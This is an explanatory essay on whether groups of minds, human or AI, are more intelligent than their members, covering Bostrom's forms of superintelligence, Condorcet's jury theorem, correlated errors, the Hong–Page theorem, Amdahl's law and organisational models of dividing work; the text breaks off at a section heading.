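# Whether many minds working together multiply intelligence

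## What it means for a group to be more intelligent than its members

A group has collective intelligence when its members, whether people, animals or machines, solve problems better together than they would separately. Psychologists study it in teams and juries, biologists in ant colonies, economists in firms and, more recently, computer scientists in groups of AI programs that exchange messages. They all ask whether joining many limited minds produces a more intelligent whole or only a larger one. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed a large, well-organised system of lesser minds as one form that an intelligence far beyond the human level could take.

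Whether a group is more intelligent than its members depends heavily on what one compares the group with, as a 2025 chess game illustrates. On April 4, Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, began a game on Chess.com against anyone who wanted to join the other side. His opponents, who numbered about 143,000 according to Michigan Public (2025), chose their moves by vote, and the game ended in a draw six and a half weeks later. *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, TarjeiJS's account on the organiser's own site, reports that five titled coaches advised the crowd, whose members posted more than 30,000 forum comments and cast 508,000 votes over 32 moves. That is roughly 16,000 votes a move, so most of the 143,000 did not vote on most moves.

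The crowd almost certainly played better than its typical member would have. On the fifth move, 35% of the voters picked a bishop move that loses a piece, and the sound alternative won by only 700 votes. A random voter playing alone would have had about a one in three chance of making that blunder. It is much harder to tell whether the crowd played better than its best member. One of the coaches, Benjamin Bok, is a grandmaster, and grandmasters do sometimes draw with Carlsen. Nobody had Bok play the same game alone with as many days to think, and nobody ran the vote without the coaches and the forum, which would have shown how much the voting helped apart from the advice. One game is also weak evidence. In a similar event in 2024, about 70,000 players lost to the former world champion Viswanathan Anand, according to Popular Science's *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess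 player*, and an earlier crowd lost to Garry Kasparov in 1999.

### Committee, corporation and hive mind

Carlsen's opponents worked mostly as a committee. In a committee, members form their own judgements, and a rule, such as a vote or an average, turns these into one decision. This takes very little organisation, since nobody needs a special role, but the rule can only use the judgements the members bring to it.

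A corporation, in the sense used here, divides work among members with different roles. Rules settle who passes what to whom, and no single member has to understand the whole. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading guide to Bostrom's book, gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a Target store. The employee who steps in acts no faster than any other individual would. The company did its thinking beforehand, perhaps over months or years, when it set up the procedures and incentives that put a capable person near the door. Companies, governments and academic fields are often slower than the people in them, partly because they work this way.

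The members of a hive mind share internal state (memories, perceptions or learned skills), whereas the members of a committee or corporation exchange messages about it. Humans cannot share internal state, so a speaker has to compress a thought into words that the listener must then interpret. Social insects, which gave the idea its name, also exchange signals. Software can share internal state much more easily than humans can.

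A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by making these predictions one after another. It reads and writes in tokens, which are roughly word fragments, and developers also measure its output and cost in tokens. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop in which it plans, uses tools such as a search engine or a code editor, and acts on the results. One model can run as thousands of agents at once, each with its own task and record of what it has done.

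Copying such an agent can include that record. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) stress that a digital system's memory state copies as perfectly as its code, so a thousand new instances can start with the experience of one. Instances of the same model can even pool the numerical adjustments that training makes to the model. One speculative future they describe has huge collectives of near-identical sub-agents that share knowledge continuously, like the Borg of *Star Trek*, a fictional species that thinks as one. They also describe other possibilities, including a market of very diverse specialists. The groups of agents that researchers test today mostly exchange text, so they are more like committees or small corporations, sometimes with a shared message board as a modest step towards shared memory.

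### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom defines three ways a system could surpass humans, and *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) reproduces his definitions word for word. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and its overall performance "across many very general domains vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". It could do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, just as humans can do intellectual work that other animals cannot.

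By definition, the collective form must outstrip "current" systems, which include today's companies, states and research communities. This is why AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* places corporations closest to the collective form but does not count them as superintelligent, though others dispute this. Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligent system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The system may be a collective of millions of instances. They set the bar this high partly to avoid having to say where an individual ends and a group begins.

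Adding minds can help less than speeding one up. A person running at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one. The reading guide generalises from this case that a collective needs a task that splits into parts, has more communication overhead, and cannot produce any single item as quickly as a fast mind can. A comparable speed superintelligence should therefore be able to do anything a collective one can. One objection is that groups bring together people with different knowledge and approaches. The guide's answer is that one fast mind could try varied approaches in turn. That seems right for approaches but is less convincing for knowledge, which the fast mind would have to acquire first.

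Bostrom holds that the three forms differ in what they can do directly but could eventually achieve the same things, since any of them could create the others. On this view, a collective of ordinary minds could matter mainly for what it builds.

### Four yardsticks

The weakest standard for a group is to outperform its average member, which research on teams calls weak synergy. A group that outperforms its best member has strong synergy. Both *Collective intelligence in teams* and *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together* use the terms this way. Groups often fail to achieve strong synergy, and sometimes fail to achieve even weak synergy.

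Neither standard accounts for how much work the group does. Four people who confer for an hour use at least four hours of labour, and it would be odd to credit their discussion with a gain they could have got by forming separate opinions and voting. A third standard therefore compares the group with a vote of independent members who do the same total amount of work. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea in its tests of AI agents, measuring work in tokens. It sets the number of independent voters by dividing the tokens the group uses by the average number one agent uses alone. If a group uses 24,000 tokens on a problem and a lone agent averages 4,000, the group has to beat the majority vote of six agents working independently.

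The most demanding yardstick counts a problem as solved if any one of the independent members gets it right. This is the any-of-n score, which computer scientists write as pass@n. If each of n members solves a given problem with probability *p*, independently of the rest, at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

When *p* is one half, two members reach 75% and three reach 87.5%. Twenty members are so close to 100% that adding another makes no noticeable difference.

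He and colleagues prove that no method of choosing among independent answers can beat this score, whether the method is a vote, a comparison of confidence or a clever judge. No method can choose the right answer if nobody has written it down. A group that beats the score at equal cost must have produced correct answers through what its members told each other.

The any-of-n score can be unfairly generous to the independent members, though. If four people who know nothing guess at a question with four options, there is a 68% chance that at least one is right, but that doesn't help anyone who has to act on the answer. So a group can fall short of any-of-n and still be well worth having. The order of the two middle yardsticks, the best member and the vote, also varies. Where members differ greatly in skill, as in the chess crowd, the best member may be harder to beat than the vote. Among copies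 of one AI model, the gap between the average and best member largely disappears, and the vote is usually harder to beat.

### More work, fewer errors, new solutions

A group that passes one of these yardsticks may have gained in different ways. It may do more in the same time (throughput), make fewer mistakes on problems its members could already attempt (accuracy), or solve problems that no member could solve alone (reach). *Superintelligence 5* draws a similar distinction with a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. On that account, collective intelligence is a means to such improvements and hardly a separate kind of improvement.

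Reach is the gain that bears most directly on superintelligence, and also the easiest to claim too quickly. In one kind of test that He and colleagues use, each of four agents holds some of the decisive facts, while the facts that all four have point to a wrong answer. An agent working alone tends to choose that answer. If the agents pass on their facts, the group can find the right answer, which no member could have found with only its own facts. But the members lacked information, and an agent that had all the facts from the start could often have solved the problem alone. It would be much more striking if a group solved problems that were beyond the ability of every member, even one with all the facts.

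When time is limited, a group's higher throughput can also let it complete tasks that no member could. A survey that would take one person 300 years might take a hundred people three. This would count under Bostrom's definition of the collective form, which looks only at overall performance, though some readers will call it more labour and no more intelligence.

### Steiner's types of task

What gain a group can expect depends a good deal on the task. The psychologist Ivan Steiner proposed the standard classification of tasks in 1972. *Group Performance and Leadership* (Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck, 2012) describes it, along with a group's potential, which is what the same members would achieve if they worked separately and their contributions were combined in the best possible way. A group's actual performance equals this potential, minus the losses and plus any gains that come from working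 together. To measure the potential, experimenters use nominal groups, whose members work in separate rooms and whose results the experimenter combines afterwards.

| Type of task | Example | The group's potential | Effect of adding members | Yardstick the potential allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Pulling a weight | The sum of what members do alone | Rises in proportion | Passes the best member, in quantity |
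| Disjunctive | Choosing one solution to a problem | The best member's result | Rises, by less each time | Passes the average member; equals any-of-n |
| Conjunctive | Climbing a mountain on one rope | The weakest member's result | Falls | Passes none |

Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck use a hypothetical example to show why a group's potential is the right baseline for additive tasks. If individuals pull 100 kg on average and groups of four pull 105 kg, the groups beat the average member but fall nearly three quarters short of their 400 kg potential.

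In disjunctive tasks, a group can at best match the member who does best on a given problem. Over a long series of problems, however, different members will do best on different ones, so a group that always picked the right proposal would outperform every individual in it. Whether a group can do this depends largely on whether its members recognise a correct solution when they see it, which psychologists call the eureka effect. If they don't, the member who has the answer may fail to persuade the others.

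Larger groups do worse on conjunctive tasks, in which every member must succeed. If each climber has an independent 90% chance of getting past a difficult overhang, a party of ten has only a 35% chance of getting everyone past it. Dividing the work helps because the strongest climbers can go ahead, fix ropes and pull the others up, so the party is no longer limited by its weakest member.

Estimation is another type of task. *Task performance*, teaching notes from the University of Oregon, describes such tasks as compensatory. The group's average should be more accurate than most members' estimates, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

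On a single problem with one right answer, none of these ways of combining separate efforts does better than any-of-n. To do better, the members have to improve each other's thinking or split the problem among themselves.

Steiner's categories are also broad. *The Task Space*, a later framework for research on teams, faults the older classifications for hiding differences within each type. A crossword and an algebraic equation both have a correct answer, but one requires vocabulary and the other mathematics, and working together may not help equally with both. Large projects usually mix the types. A software team adds up its members' output and chooses one design among several, and one person's faulty module can crash the whole program.

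## What mathematics says about votes and averages

In 1785 the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet worked out how much a group can gain just by voting. His jury theorem concerns questions with two possible answers, one of which is correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), it assumes that all voters have the same probability *p* of being right, which is more than one half, and that they are right or wrong independently of one another. If both assumptions hold, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its reliability approaches certainty.

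For an odd number of voters *n*, the probability that the majority is right is

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. Each term is the chance that exactly k voters are right. If three voters are each right 60% of the time, there is a 0.216 chance that all three are right and a 0.432 chance that exactly two are, which makes 0.648.

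| Each voter is right | 3 voters | 11 voters | 101 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 0.648 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 51% of the time | 0.515 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| 40% of the time | 0.352 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

A group of voters who barely beat a coin toss has to be much larger to be as accurate. It takes about 10,000 voters who are each right 51% of the time to do as well as 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time.

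The proof in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) adds voters two at a time, which also helps explain the bottom row of the table. Two newcomers can change the result only if the majority is ahead by a single vote and both of them vote against it. With three voters at 60%, there is a 0.104 chance that two newcomers correct a wrong majority and a 0.069 chance that they overturn a right one, so accuracy rises by 0.035. The ratio of these two chances is always *p* to 1 − *p*. Each added pair therefore raises accuracy when members are right more than half the time and lowers it when they are right less than half the time. If members are more likely to be wrong than right on a question, a large group is almost certain to get it wrong.

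*Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that when independent voters are equally reliable, no other way of combining their votes makes fewer errors than majority rule. This is no longer true when some voters are more reliable than others. Suppose an expert who is right 90% of the time votes with four people who are right 60% of the time. The majority of the five is right only 79% of the time, so the group would do better to let the expert decide. Groups with the same average skill can also differ in accuracy. *More, better or different?* (2024) gives the example of three jurors who are right 70% of the time on average. If all three are at 70%, their majority is right 78% of the time. If two are always right and the third is right 10% of the time, the majority is never wrong.

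The margin of a vote also indicates how likely the majority is to be right. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, consider someone who puts the same question to several AI models. If fourteen independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 94% of the time. But when they split eight to six, the majority is right only 84.5% of the time. Two such advisers who agreed would be equally strong evidence, because under Condorcet's assumptions only the difference between the two vote counts matters. Good panels also split often. Among twenty independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, at least two dissent in about 61% of cases, although the majority is almost never wrong.

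### Correlated errors

Independence is much harder to secure than it looks. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing each other, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they may still have heard the same witness, learned the same concepts or sat in the same hot room. If one juror is wrong because a witness lied, the others are more likely to be wrong too.

The cost of such correlated errors is easiest to calculate for averages. Suppose *n* people estimate a quantity, their errors average out to zero in the long run, and each person's error has variance σ² (the average of its square). Let ρ be the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. When one squares the sum of the errors, there are *n* terms that each contribute σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) cross terms that each contribute ρσ². Dividing by *n*²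 gives

variance of the group's average = σ² [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] / *n*.

A group of *m* fully independent members would have a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective group size, which is the number of independent members that would be as accurate as the actual group:

effective group size = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

If the correlation between members' errors is ρ = 0.2, ten members count as 3.6 independent ones and a hundred count as 4.8. The count approaches 1/ρ as the group grows, so it can never exceed 5. Going from 100 members to 200 adds less than a tenth of an independent member. With a correlation of 0.1, ten members count as 5.3, more than a group of any size can reach at 0.2. So once a group has a few members, making their errors less alike often helps more than adding people. The same seems to hold for AI agents. *Understanding Agent Scaling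 in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* reports that two diverse agents can match sixteen similar ones.

The formula doesn't carry over to votes. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) makes the general point that adding voters achieves little if their votes are highly correlated. How little depends on where the correlation comes from. For example, two very large crowds might both have members who are each right 60% of the time and a correlation of 0.2 between any two votes, but the correlation might have a different source in each crowd.

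In one crowd, everybody repeats the same shared opinion in a fifth of all cases and judges independently in the rest. The shared opinion is right 60% of the time and the independent majority is practically always right, so the crowd is right 92% of the time. The other crowd has an opinion leader, who is also right 60% of the time. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) models this with voters who each copy the leader with some probability π and otherwise follow their own judgement. Any two voters then have a correlation of π², so π must be about 0.45 to match the first crowd's correlation of 0.2. When the leader is wrong, only about a third of the voters are right, so the majority is wrong too. However large this crowd is, it is right only 60% of the time, the same as the leader alone.

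Five independent voters would be right 68% of the time, so the formula for averages would overrate the crowd with the leader and badly underrate the other crowd. A little copying can be harmless. If voters in this example copied the leader less than one time in six, their independent votes would outweigh the leader's mistakes, and a large enough crowd would still be almost certain to be right.

Agreement is also much weaker evidence when errors are correlated. Ten independent voters who are each right 60% of the time are right 98% of the time when they are unanimous. Ten members of the crowd with the shared opinion are right only 61% of the time when they are unanimous, because they have usually just repeated that opinion. Sasahara and colleagues similarly argue that users who see only the verdicts of a panel of AI advisers cannot tell whether a unanimous panel is right.

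More realistic versions of Condorcet's theorem allow for shared evidence that is sometimes misleading. Suppose the evidence is sound in 90% of trials, and each juror then has a 70% chance of being right. In the other 10% it is misleading, and each juror's chance falls to 30%. Jurors are then right 66% of the time overall. If their votes were independent, a jury of 101 would make fewer than one error in a thousand trials. Because they share evidence, the jury errs in about one trial in ten, since the majority is almost always wrong when the evidence is misleading. Adding jurors would not lower that error rate, but better evidence might.

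### The diversity prediction theorem

The social scientist Scott Page popularised a compact formula for why averages do so well, the diversity prediction theorem:

crowd's squared error = average squared error of the members − diversity.

The crowd's estimate here is the average of the individual guesses, and diversity is the average squared distance of the guesses from that estimate. Suppose three people guess the weight of a crate that weighs 100 kg. They say 80, 110 and 125, which average 105, so the crowd's squared error is 25. The individual squared errors are 400, 100 and 625, which average 375. The squared distances of the guesses from 105 are 625, 25 and 400, so the diversity is 350. Subtracting 350 from 375 gives 25, the crowd's squared error.

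For any set of guesses, the crowd's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus the diversity of their guesses. The crowd's estimate is the average of the guesses, and diversity is their average squared distance from it. Each person's error is the difference between their guess and the crowd's estimate plus the difference between that estimate and the truth. Squaring these sums and averaging them cancels the cross terms, because the differences between the guesses and their own average add up to zero. Since diversity can't be negative, the crowd's squared error is never larger than the average squared error of its members. By this measure, averaging achieves weak synergy, meaning the crowd does better than its average member, whenever the guesses differ at all.

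It doesn't guarantee more than that. The crowd in this example is more accurate than its best member, with an error of 5 kg against 10 kg. But if the second person had guessed 101 kg, the crowd's average would have been 102 kg, which is less accurate than that person's guess. Adding diversity doesn't necessarily make a crowd more accurate either. If the second person had guessed 170 kg, diversity would have risen from 350 to 1,350, but the average squared error would have risen even more, from 375 to 1,975, and the crowd would have been wrong by 25 kg.

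Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, stresses that ability and diversity play asymmetric roles here, and accuses Page of a basic mathematical error in arguing for diversity. If the members make no errors, the crowd makes none either, whereas a highly diverse crowd can still be very wrong. Diversity can never exceed the average squared error, so a crowd can be very diverse only if its members are on average very inaccurate. If everybody overestimates the crate's weight by 10 kg, the average does too.

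### The Hong–Page theorem

Votes and averages combine finished answers. Lu Hong and Page also studied people working on each other's answers, in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They concluded that a team picked at random from a diverse pool of capable problem-solvers can outperform a team of the best individuals. In *Making the Difference*, Page attributes this benefit to superadditivity, meaning that several tools used together achieve more than the sum of what each achieves alone, so the benefit doesn't come from errors cancelling.

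In their model, a problem-solver is a rule that takes a possible answer and either improves it or leaves it unchanged. A team works as a relay, in which each solver improves the current answer as far as it can and passes it on, until no solver can improve it further. Romaniega gives a small example with four possible answers, of which *d* is the best. His example also has a third solver, which adds nothing to what these two can do.

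| Answer received | Its value | Solver 1 returns | Solver 2 returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.25 | *b* | *a* |
| *b* | 0.50 | *b* | *c* |
| *c* | 0.75 | *d* | *c* |
| *d* | 1.00 | *d* | *d* |

Solver 1 has the better average, but if it starts from *a*, it gets stuck at *b*. Solver 2 cannot leave *a*. Together they go from *a* to *b*, *c* and then *d*, the best answer, which neither could have found alone from *a*, however long it worked.

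The theorem needs a good many assumptions to turn this into a general result:

- All solvers rank the answers in the same way, no two answers are equally good, and there is one best answer.
- No solver ever makes an answer worse, and applying the same solver twice achieves no more than applying it once.
- Every solver fails to reach the best answer from at least one starting point.
- Whenever the current answer is not the best, some solver in the pool can improve it.
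- One solver has a better average than all the others.
- There are unlimited identical copies of each solver.

*Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), by the mathematician Abigail Thompson, is an influential critique of Hong and Page's theorem. Thompson illustrates the theorem with six solvers, one for each face of a die. A team chosen by fifty rolls almost certainly includes all six, so by assumption it always finds the best answer. The best fifty solvers from 10,000 rolls are almost certainly fifty copies of the single best solver. By assumption, they do no better than one copy and sometimes fail. The random team therefore wins, but Thompson argues that this does little more than restate the assumptions. The result also has no bearing on whom a company should hire, because a company doesn't choose from thousands of copies of each applicant. Thompson also found a mistake in the theorem.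 Hong and Page had not ruled out ties between answers, and without that condition there are counterexamples.

Much of the later argument is about a computer simulation that Hong and Page ran alongside the theorem. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, repeated it with a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random height that stands for the quality of an answer. A solver is a list of three step lengths between 1 and 12. It tries each step in turn, moves whenever that takes it higher, and stops when none of the three does. In 1,000 runs, teams of nine random solvers reached an average height of 94.8, against 92.5 for teams of the nine best. The random team won 97.6% of the time. The best solvers seem to lose because they are too similar. With one set of heights, all nine used the steps 4 and 12, so they tended to get stuck in the same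 places.

Thompson had also reproduced the result but attributed it to randomness, which often improves algorithms. The teams she built to be as diverse as possible, by Hong and Page's measure, did worse than the median random team. But that measure doesn't reflect how many different steps a team's members have among them. Grim and colleagues built teams to cover as many different steps as possible, and these clearly beat the random ones, which is fairly strong evidence against Thompson's explanation.

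They also found that the result is fragile. On a completely random landscape, a solver that does well on one problem does no better than others on the next, so the "best" solvers may just be the luckiest. Grim and colleagues therefore smoothed the landscape, so that neighbouring answers had similar values and skill carried over between problems. Beyond a modest amount of smoothing, the teams of the best solvers did slightly better. Giving the solvers a wider choice of steps reversed the result again.

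Researchers still disagree about the theorem. In *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017), Kuehn replies that Thompson's mathematical criticisms are incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, but values her discussion of randomisation. Romaniega sides with Thompson and proves a rival theorem, without the identical copies, in which ability beats diversity. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* accepts that diversity may sometimes beat ability but finds that Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence of when it does. In *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?* (2025), Barrett argues that critics were too quick to dismiss the theorem as irrelevant to real democracies.

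The theorem holds once ties are ruled out, so most of this dispute is about its assumptions. The most doubtful assumption for hard problems is that somebody can always improve the current answer. A hundred amateurs with very different backgrounds may all get stuck at the same step of a proof. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* summarises earlier research that fits with this, in which diversity matters more for estimating quantities and ability tends to matter more for difficult technical problems. The assumption about copies is much less strange for software than for job applicants. A thousand copies of a program that always gives the same output would achieve no more than one. Language models usually vary their output from one run to the next, so copies of them are not quite as redundant.

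### The discursive dilemma

Groups often have to answer several connected questions, and their majority votes can contradict one another even if every member is consistent. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. In the usual example, three judges must decide whether a defendant owes damages. Under the law, the defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

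| | Valid contract? | Contract broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers do not follow the law, even though each judge's answers do. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no method, including majority rule, can always turn consistent individual judgements into a complete and consistent group judgement if it treats all members alike and handles every question in the same way. They later used the result as a starting point for their account of groups as agents in their own right.

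A court can avoid this problem by voting only on the two premises and deriving the verdict, or by voting only on the verdict, but the two methods differ in accuracy. Suppose each judge has an independent 70% chance of being right about each premise, and both premises are true. Three judges who vote on the premises get both right 61% of the time. Each judge alone gets both right 49% of the time, so a direct vote on liability is right slightly less than half the time and, by Condorcet's reasoning, becomes less accurate as the court grows. If only one premise is true, three judges do somewhat better by voting directly on the verdict, which is right 89% of the time, compared with 83% for voting on the premises. This is partly because judges can reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons.

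### Answers that nobody proposed

A vote can only choose among answers that members have put forward. This hardly matters for a jury, which knows the two possible verdicts in advance, but it matters a lot for an open problem such as finding a proof. If each of a hundred people has an independent 1% chance of finding the proof, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them does. No voting rule can help if nobody finds it, and if someone does, the proof would probably lose the vote unless the others could recognise that it was correct.

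Averages are a partial exception, since an average can be a number nobody guessed, like the 105 kg in the crate example. But it always lies between the lowest and highest guesses, and two failed proofs cannot be averaged. A group can also vote on a problem piece by piece. If a problem has three parts and each of three members gets a different part wrong, the majority gets every part right, although no member had the whole answer. But somebody must first find a way to split the problem into those parts, and for each part, at least one member must have the right answer.

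Centola's *The network science of collective intelligence* accordingly treats pooling guesses and collective problem-solving as separate fields. Pooling doesn't need communication, and according to a large body of research, social influence can make it less accurate. In collective problem-solving, members need to see and build on each other's work, as the two solvers did when they passed an answer back and forth until they reached *d*.

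## What mathematics says about dividing work

When a group votes, every member works on the whole question. A corporation gives each member part of a task, so it can finish sooner than any of them could alone. How much sooner depends on how many of the steps can be done at the same time. In a serial task, each step needs the result of the one before, just as a roof can't go up until the walls are built. A decomposable task splits into parts that people can do separately and then combine. Most real projects include both kinds of work.

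### Amdahl's law

The standard formula for such mixtures comes from computer design. Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, argued against engineers who had claimed for over a decade that single computers had reached their limits and that only many interconnected machines could bring major advances. His reasoning leads to what computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If a share *s* of the work is serial and *n* workers split the rest evenly, then

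speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*).

Suppose a task would take one person 100 hours, and 5 of those hours are serial. A hundred workers need 5 hours for the serial part and 0.95 hours for the rest, so they finish 16.8 times as fast as one person. A thousand workers finish 19.6 times as fast. The serial part always takes 5 hours, so the speed-up can never exceed 20. In the group of a hundred, 99 workers wait while one does the serial part, so the group is paid for 595 hours to do 100 hours of work.

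Once a group is this large, speeding up the serial part helps far more than hiring. Doubling the staff from 100 to 200 cuts the total from 5.95 hours to about 5.5. If the person doing the serial part worked twice as fast, the original hundred would finish in 3.45 hours. This is one reason a single fast mind can do things that many slower ones can't.

Amdahl's law assumes a task of fixed size, but people with more workers usually take on larger tasks. Suppose the part that can be split grows from 95 hours to 1,900 while the serial part stays at 5 hours. A hundred workers would finish in 24 hours and one worker in 1,905, a speed-up of about 79. Computer scientists call this Gustafson's law. Amdahl's formula gives the same speed-up, since the serial share has fallen from 5% to about 0.3%. The limit matters most when the serial part grows along with the task. A proof with twice as many steps,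 each depending on the one before, takes about twice as long however many people work on it, whereas testing twice as many chemicals adds almost no serial work.

### Communication channels and hierarchies

The formula leaves out the time that workers spend talking to each other. Fred Brooks, who had managed a large software project at IBM, pointed out in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that *n* people have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible channels of communication, one for each pair. Going from ten people to a hundred raises the number of channels from 45 to 4,950, a factor of 110.

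Time spent coordinating can cancel the whole gain from adding people. If everybody works 40 hours a week and has to spend half an hour of that with each colleague, the group's output peaks at about 40 people, who together get about as much done as 20 people who don't need to talk. At 81 people, nobody has any time left to work. Brooks concluded that adding people to a late software project makes it later, partly because the existing staff also have to train the newcomers.

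A hierarchy needs far fewer channels. If everyone in a group of 100 except the person at the top reports to one superior, 99 channels are enough. But messages take longer to arrive and lose detail as they pass through the levels.

The economist Roy Radner analysed the delay in 1993 by treating an organisation as a network of processors, each of which needs time to take in every item it receives. Suppose clerks must add up 1,024 sales figures, and each clerk can take in one figure a minute. One clerk needs 1,024 minutes. If 32 clerks add up 32 figures each and then combine their totals in pairs, they need 32 minutes plus five one-minute rounds, or 37 minutes. With 512 clerks, sixteen times as many, the work takes 11 minutes, which is only about three times as fast. Hiring more clerks cannot shorten that, because doubling their number to 1,024 would save one minute in the first stage but add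 another one-minute round of combining.

A summary of a report usually loses something that matters, although a sales total loses nothing if the total is all anyone wants. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, prove that somebody who could read every member's message could always do at least as well as somebody who sees only what a hierarchy passes up, as long as the layers in between add no evidence of their own. Such a hierarchy is therefore worth having only because nobody can read everything. The losses also compound. If a yes-or-no judgement has a 5% chance of being reversed at each handover, it loses a tenth of its remaining edge over a coin toss each time, which leaves 59% of the original edge after five handovers.

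Other hierarchies pass up only the difficult cases. In a model that the economist Luis Garicano published in 2000, workers learn to handle common problems and refer the rest to specialists, because knowledge is costly to acquire and an expert's time is scarce. If workers each meet one problem an hour and solve nine out of ten themselves, a specialist who takes an hour per problem can support ten of them. Together, the eleven people solve as many problems as ten experts would, but only one of them needs an expert's training. Referring problems upward doesn't help with those that even the people at the top can't solve.

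### Who has to agree

Organisations also divide the power to decide, and different divisions lead to different mistakes. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares hierarchies, in which each level must approve a project, with polyarchies, in which any one of several decision-makers can approve it alone. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) adds committees, which approve a project if enough members support it.

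Suppose each reviewer accepts a good project with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.3, and reviewers judge independently.

| Rule for accepting a project | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Both of two must agree | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Either of two is enough | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| Two of three must agree | 0.896 | 0.216 |

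Adding a second reviewer lets the organisation reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. Requiring both reviewers to agree keeps out most bad projects but also loses more than a third of the good ones. Letting either approve a project keeps nearly all the good ones but also accepts half the bad ones. Requiring approval from two out of three reviewers produces fewer errors of both kinds than relying on a single reviewer. Condorcet's reasoning applies here because each reviewer is right more often than not about both good and bad projects.

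The committee is not always the best choice, because the best rule depends on how much good projects earn and bad ones lose. Suppose half of 100 proposals are good. If a good project earns 1 and a bad one loses 5, requiring both of two reviewers to approve gains 9.5. Every other rule in the table makes a loss, including the committee, which loses 9.2. If a good project earns 10 and a bad one loses 1, letting either reviewer approve is best, gaining 454.5 compared with the committee's 437.2. A nuclear regulator and a fund that invests in new companies therefore have good reason to organise themselves differently, even if their reviewers are equally skilled.

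Reviews also take time. When both reviewers must agree, the second reviews only the proposals the first accepted, for an average of 1.55 reviews per proposal in this example. When either reviewer's approval is enough, the second reviews only those the first rejected, and the average is 1.45. The committee averages 2.37, even if it calls in the third member only to break a tie. Sah and Stiglitz therefore weighed the gains from more evaluation against its cost to work out the best size for each structure and the best level of consensus for a committee.

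### Stepping on toes

Researchers often can't see what others are about to discover, the way house builders can see which walls already stand, so some of them duplicate each other's work. Suppose 100 equally accessible discoveries are waiting and each researcher finds one at random. A hundred researchers will find about 63 different ones, and a second hundred will add only about 23 more.

Economists usually describe this loss with a power law. If existing knowledge stays the same, they take the rate at which *n* researchers produce new ideas to be proportional to

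*n*^λ,

where λ, the parallel-work exponent, is normally between 0 and 1. The exponent comes from the growth model in Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Many models at the time implied that an economy with more researchers would grow faster, and Jones argued that the records of industrialised countries contradicted this. With λ = 1, 100 researchers produce 100 times as much as one. With λ = 0.7 they produce 25 times as much, and with λ = 0.5 only 10 times as much.

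Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, call a λ below 1 the "stepping on toes effect". Researchers can duplicate each other's work by accident, as when two of them independently find the same improvement in inkjet printing, or deliberately, as when firms race each other for patents. A firm that hires another researcher considers researchers' average output and ignores the harm to everyone else's productivity. At λ = 0.5, one more researcher adds only half the average. This effect alone would lead firms to do too much research, but Jones and Williams conclude that a market economy typically does too little, mainly because inventors capture only part of the benefit of their inventions.

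The exponent λ applies only to people who work at the same time. If existing knowledge stayed fixed and λ were 0.5, a hundred researchers would produce ten researcher-years' worth of ideas in a year, whereas one researcher working for a century would produce a hundred. λ can also vary within a subject, because researchers who know what their colleagues are trying can avoid some duplication, though they have to spend more time talking.

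### Kinds of returns

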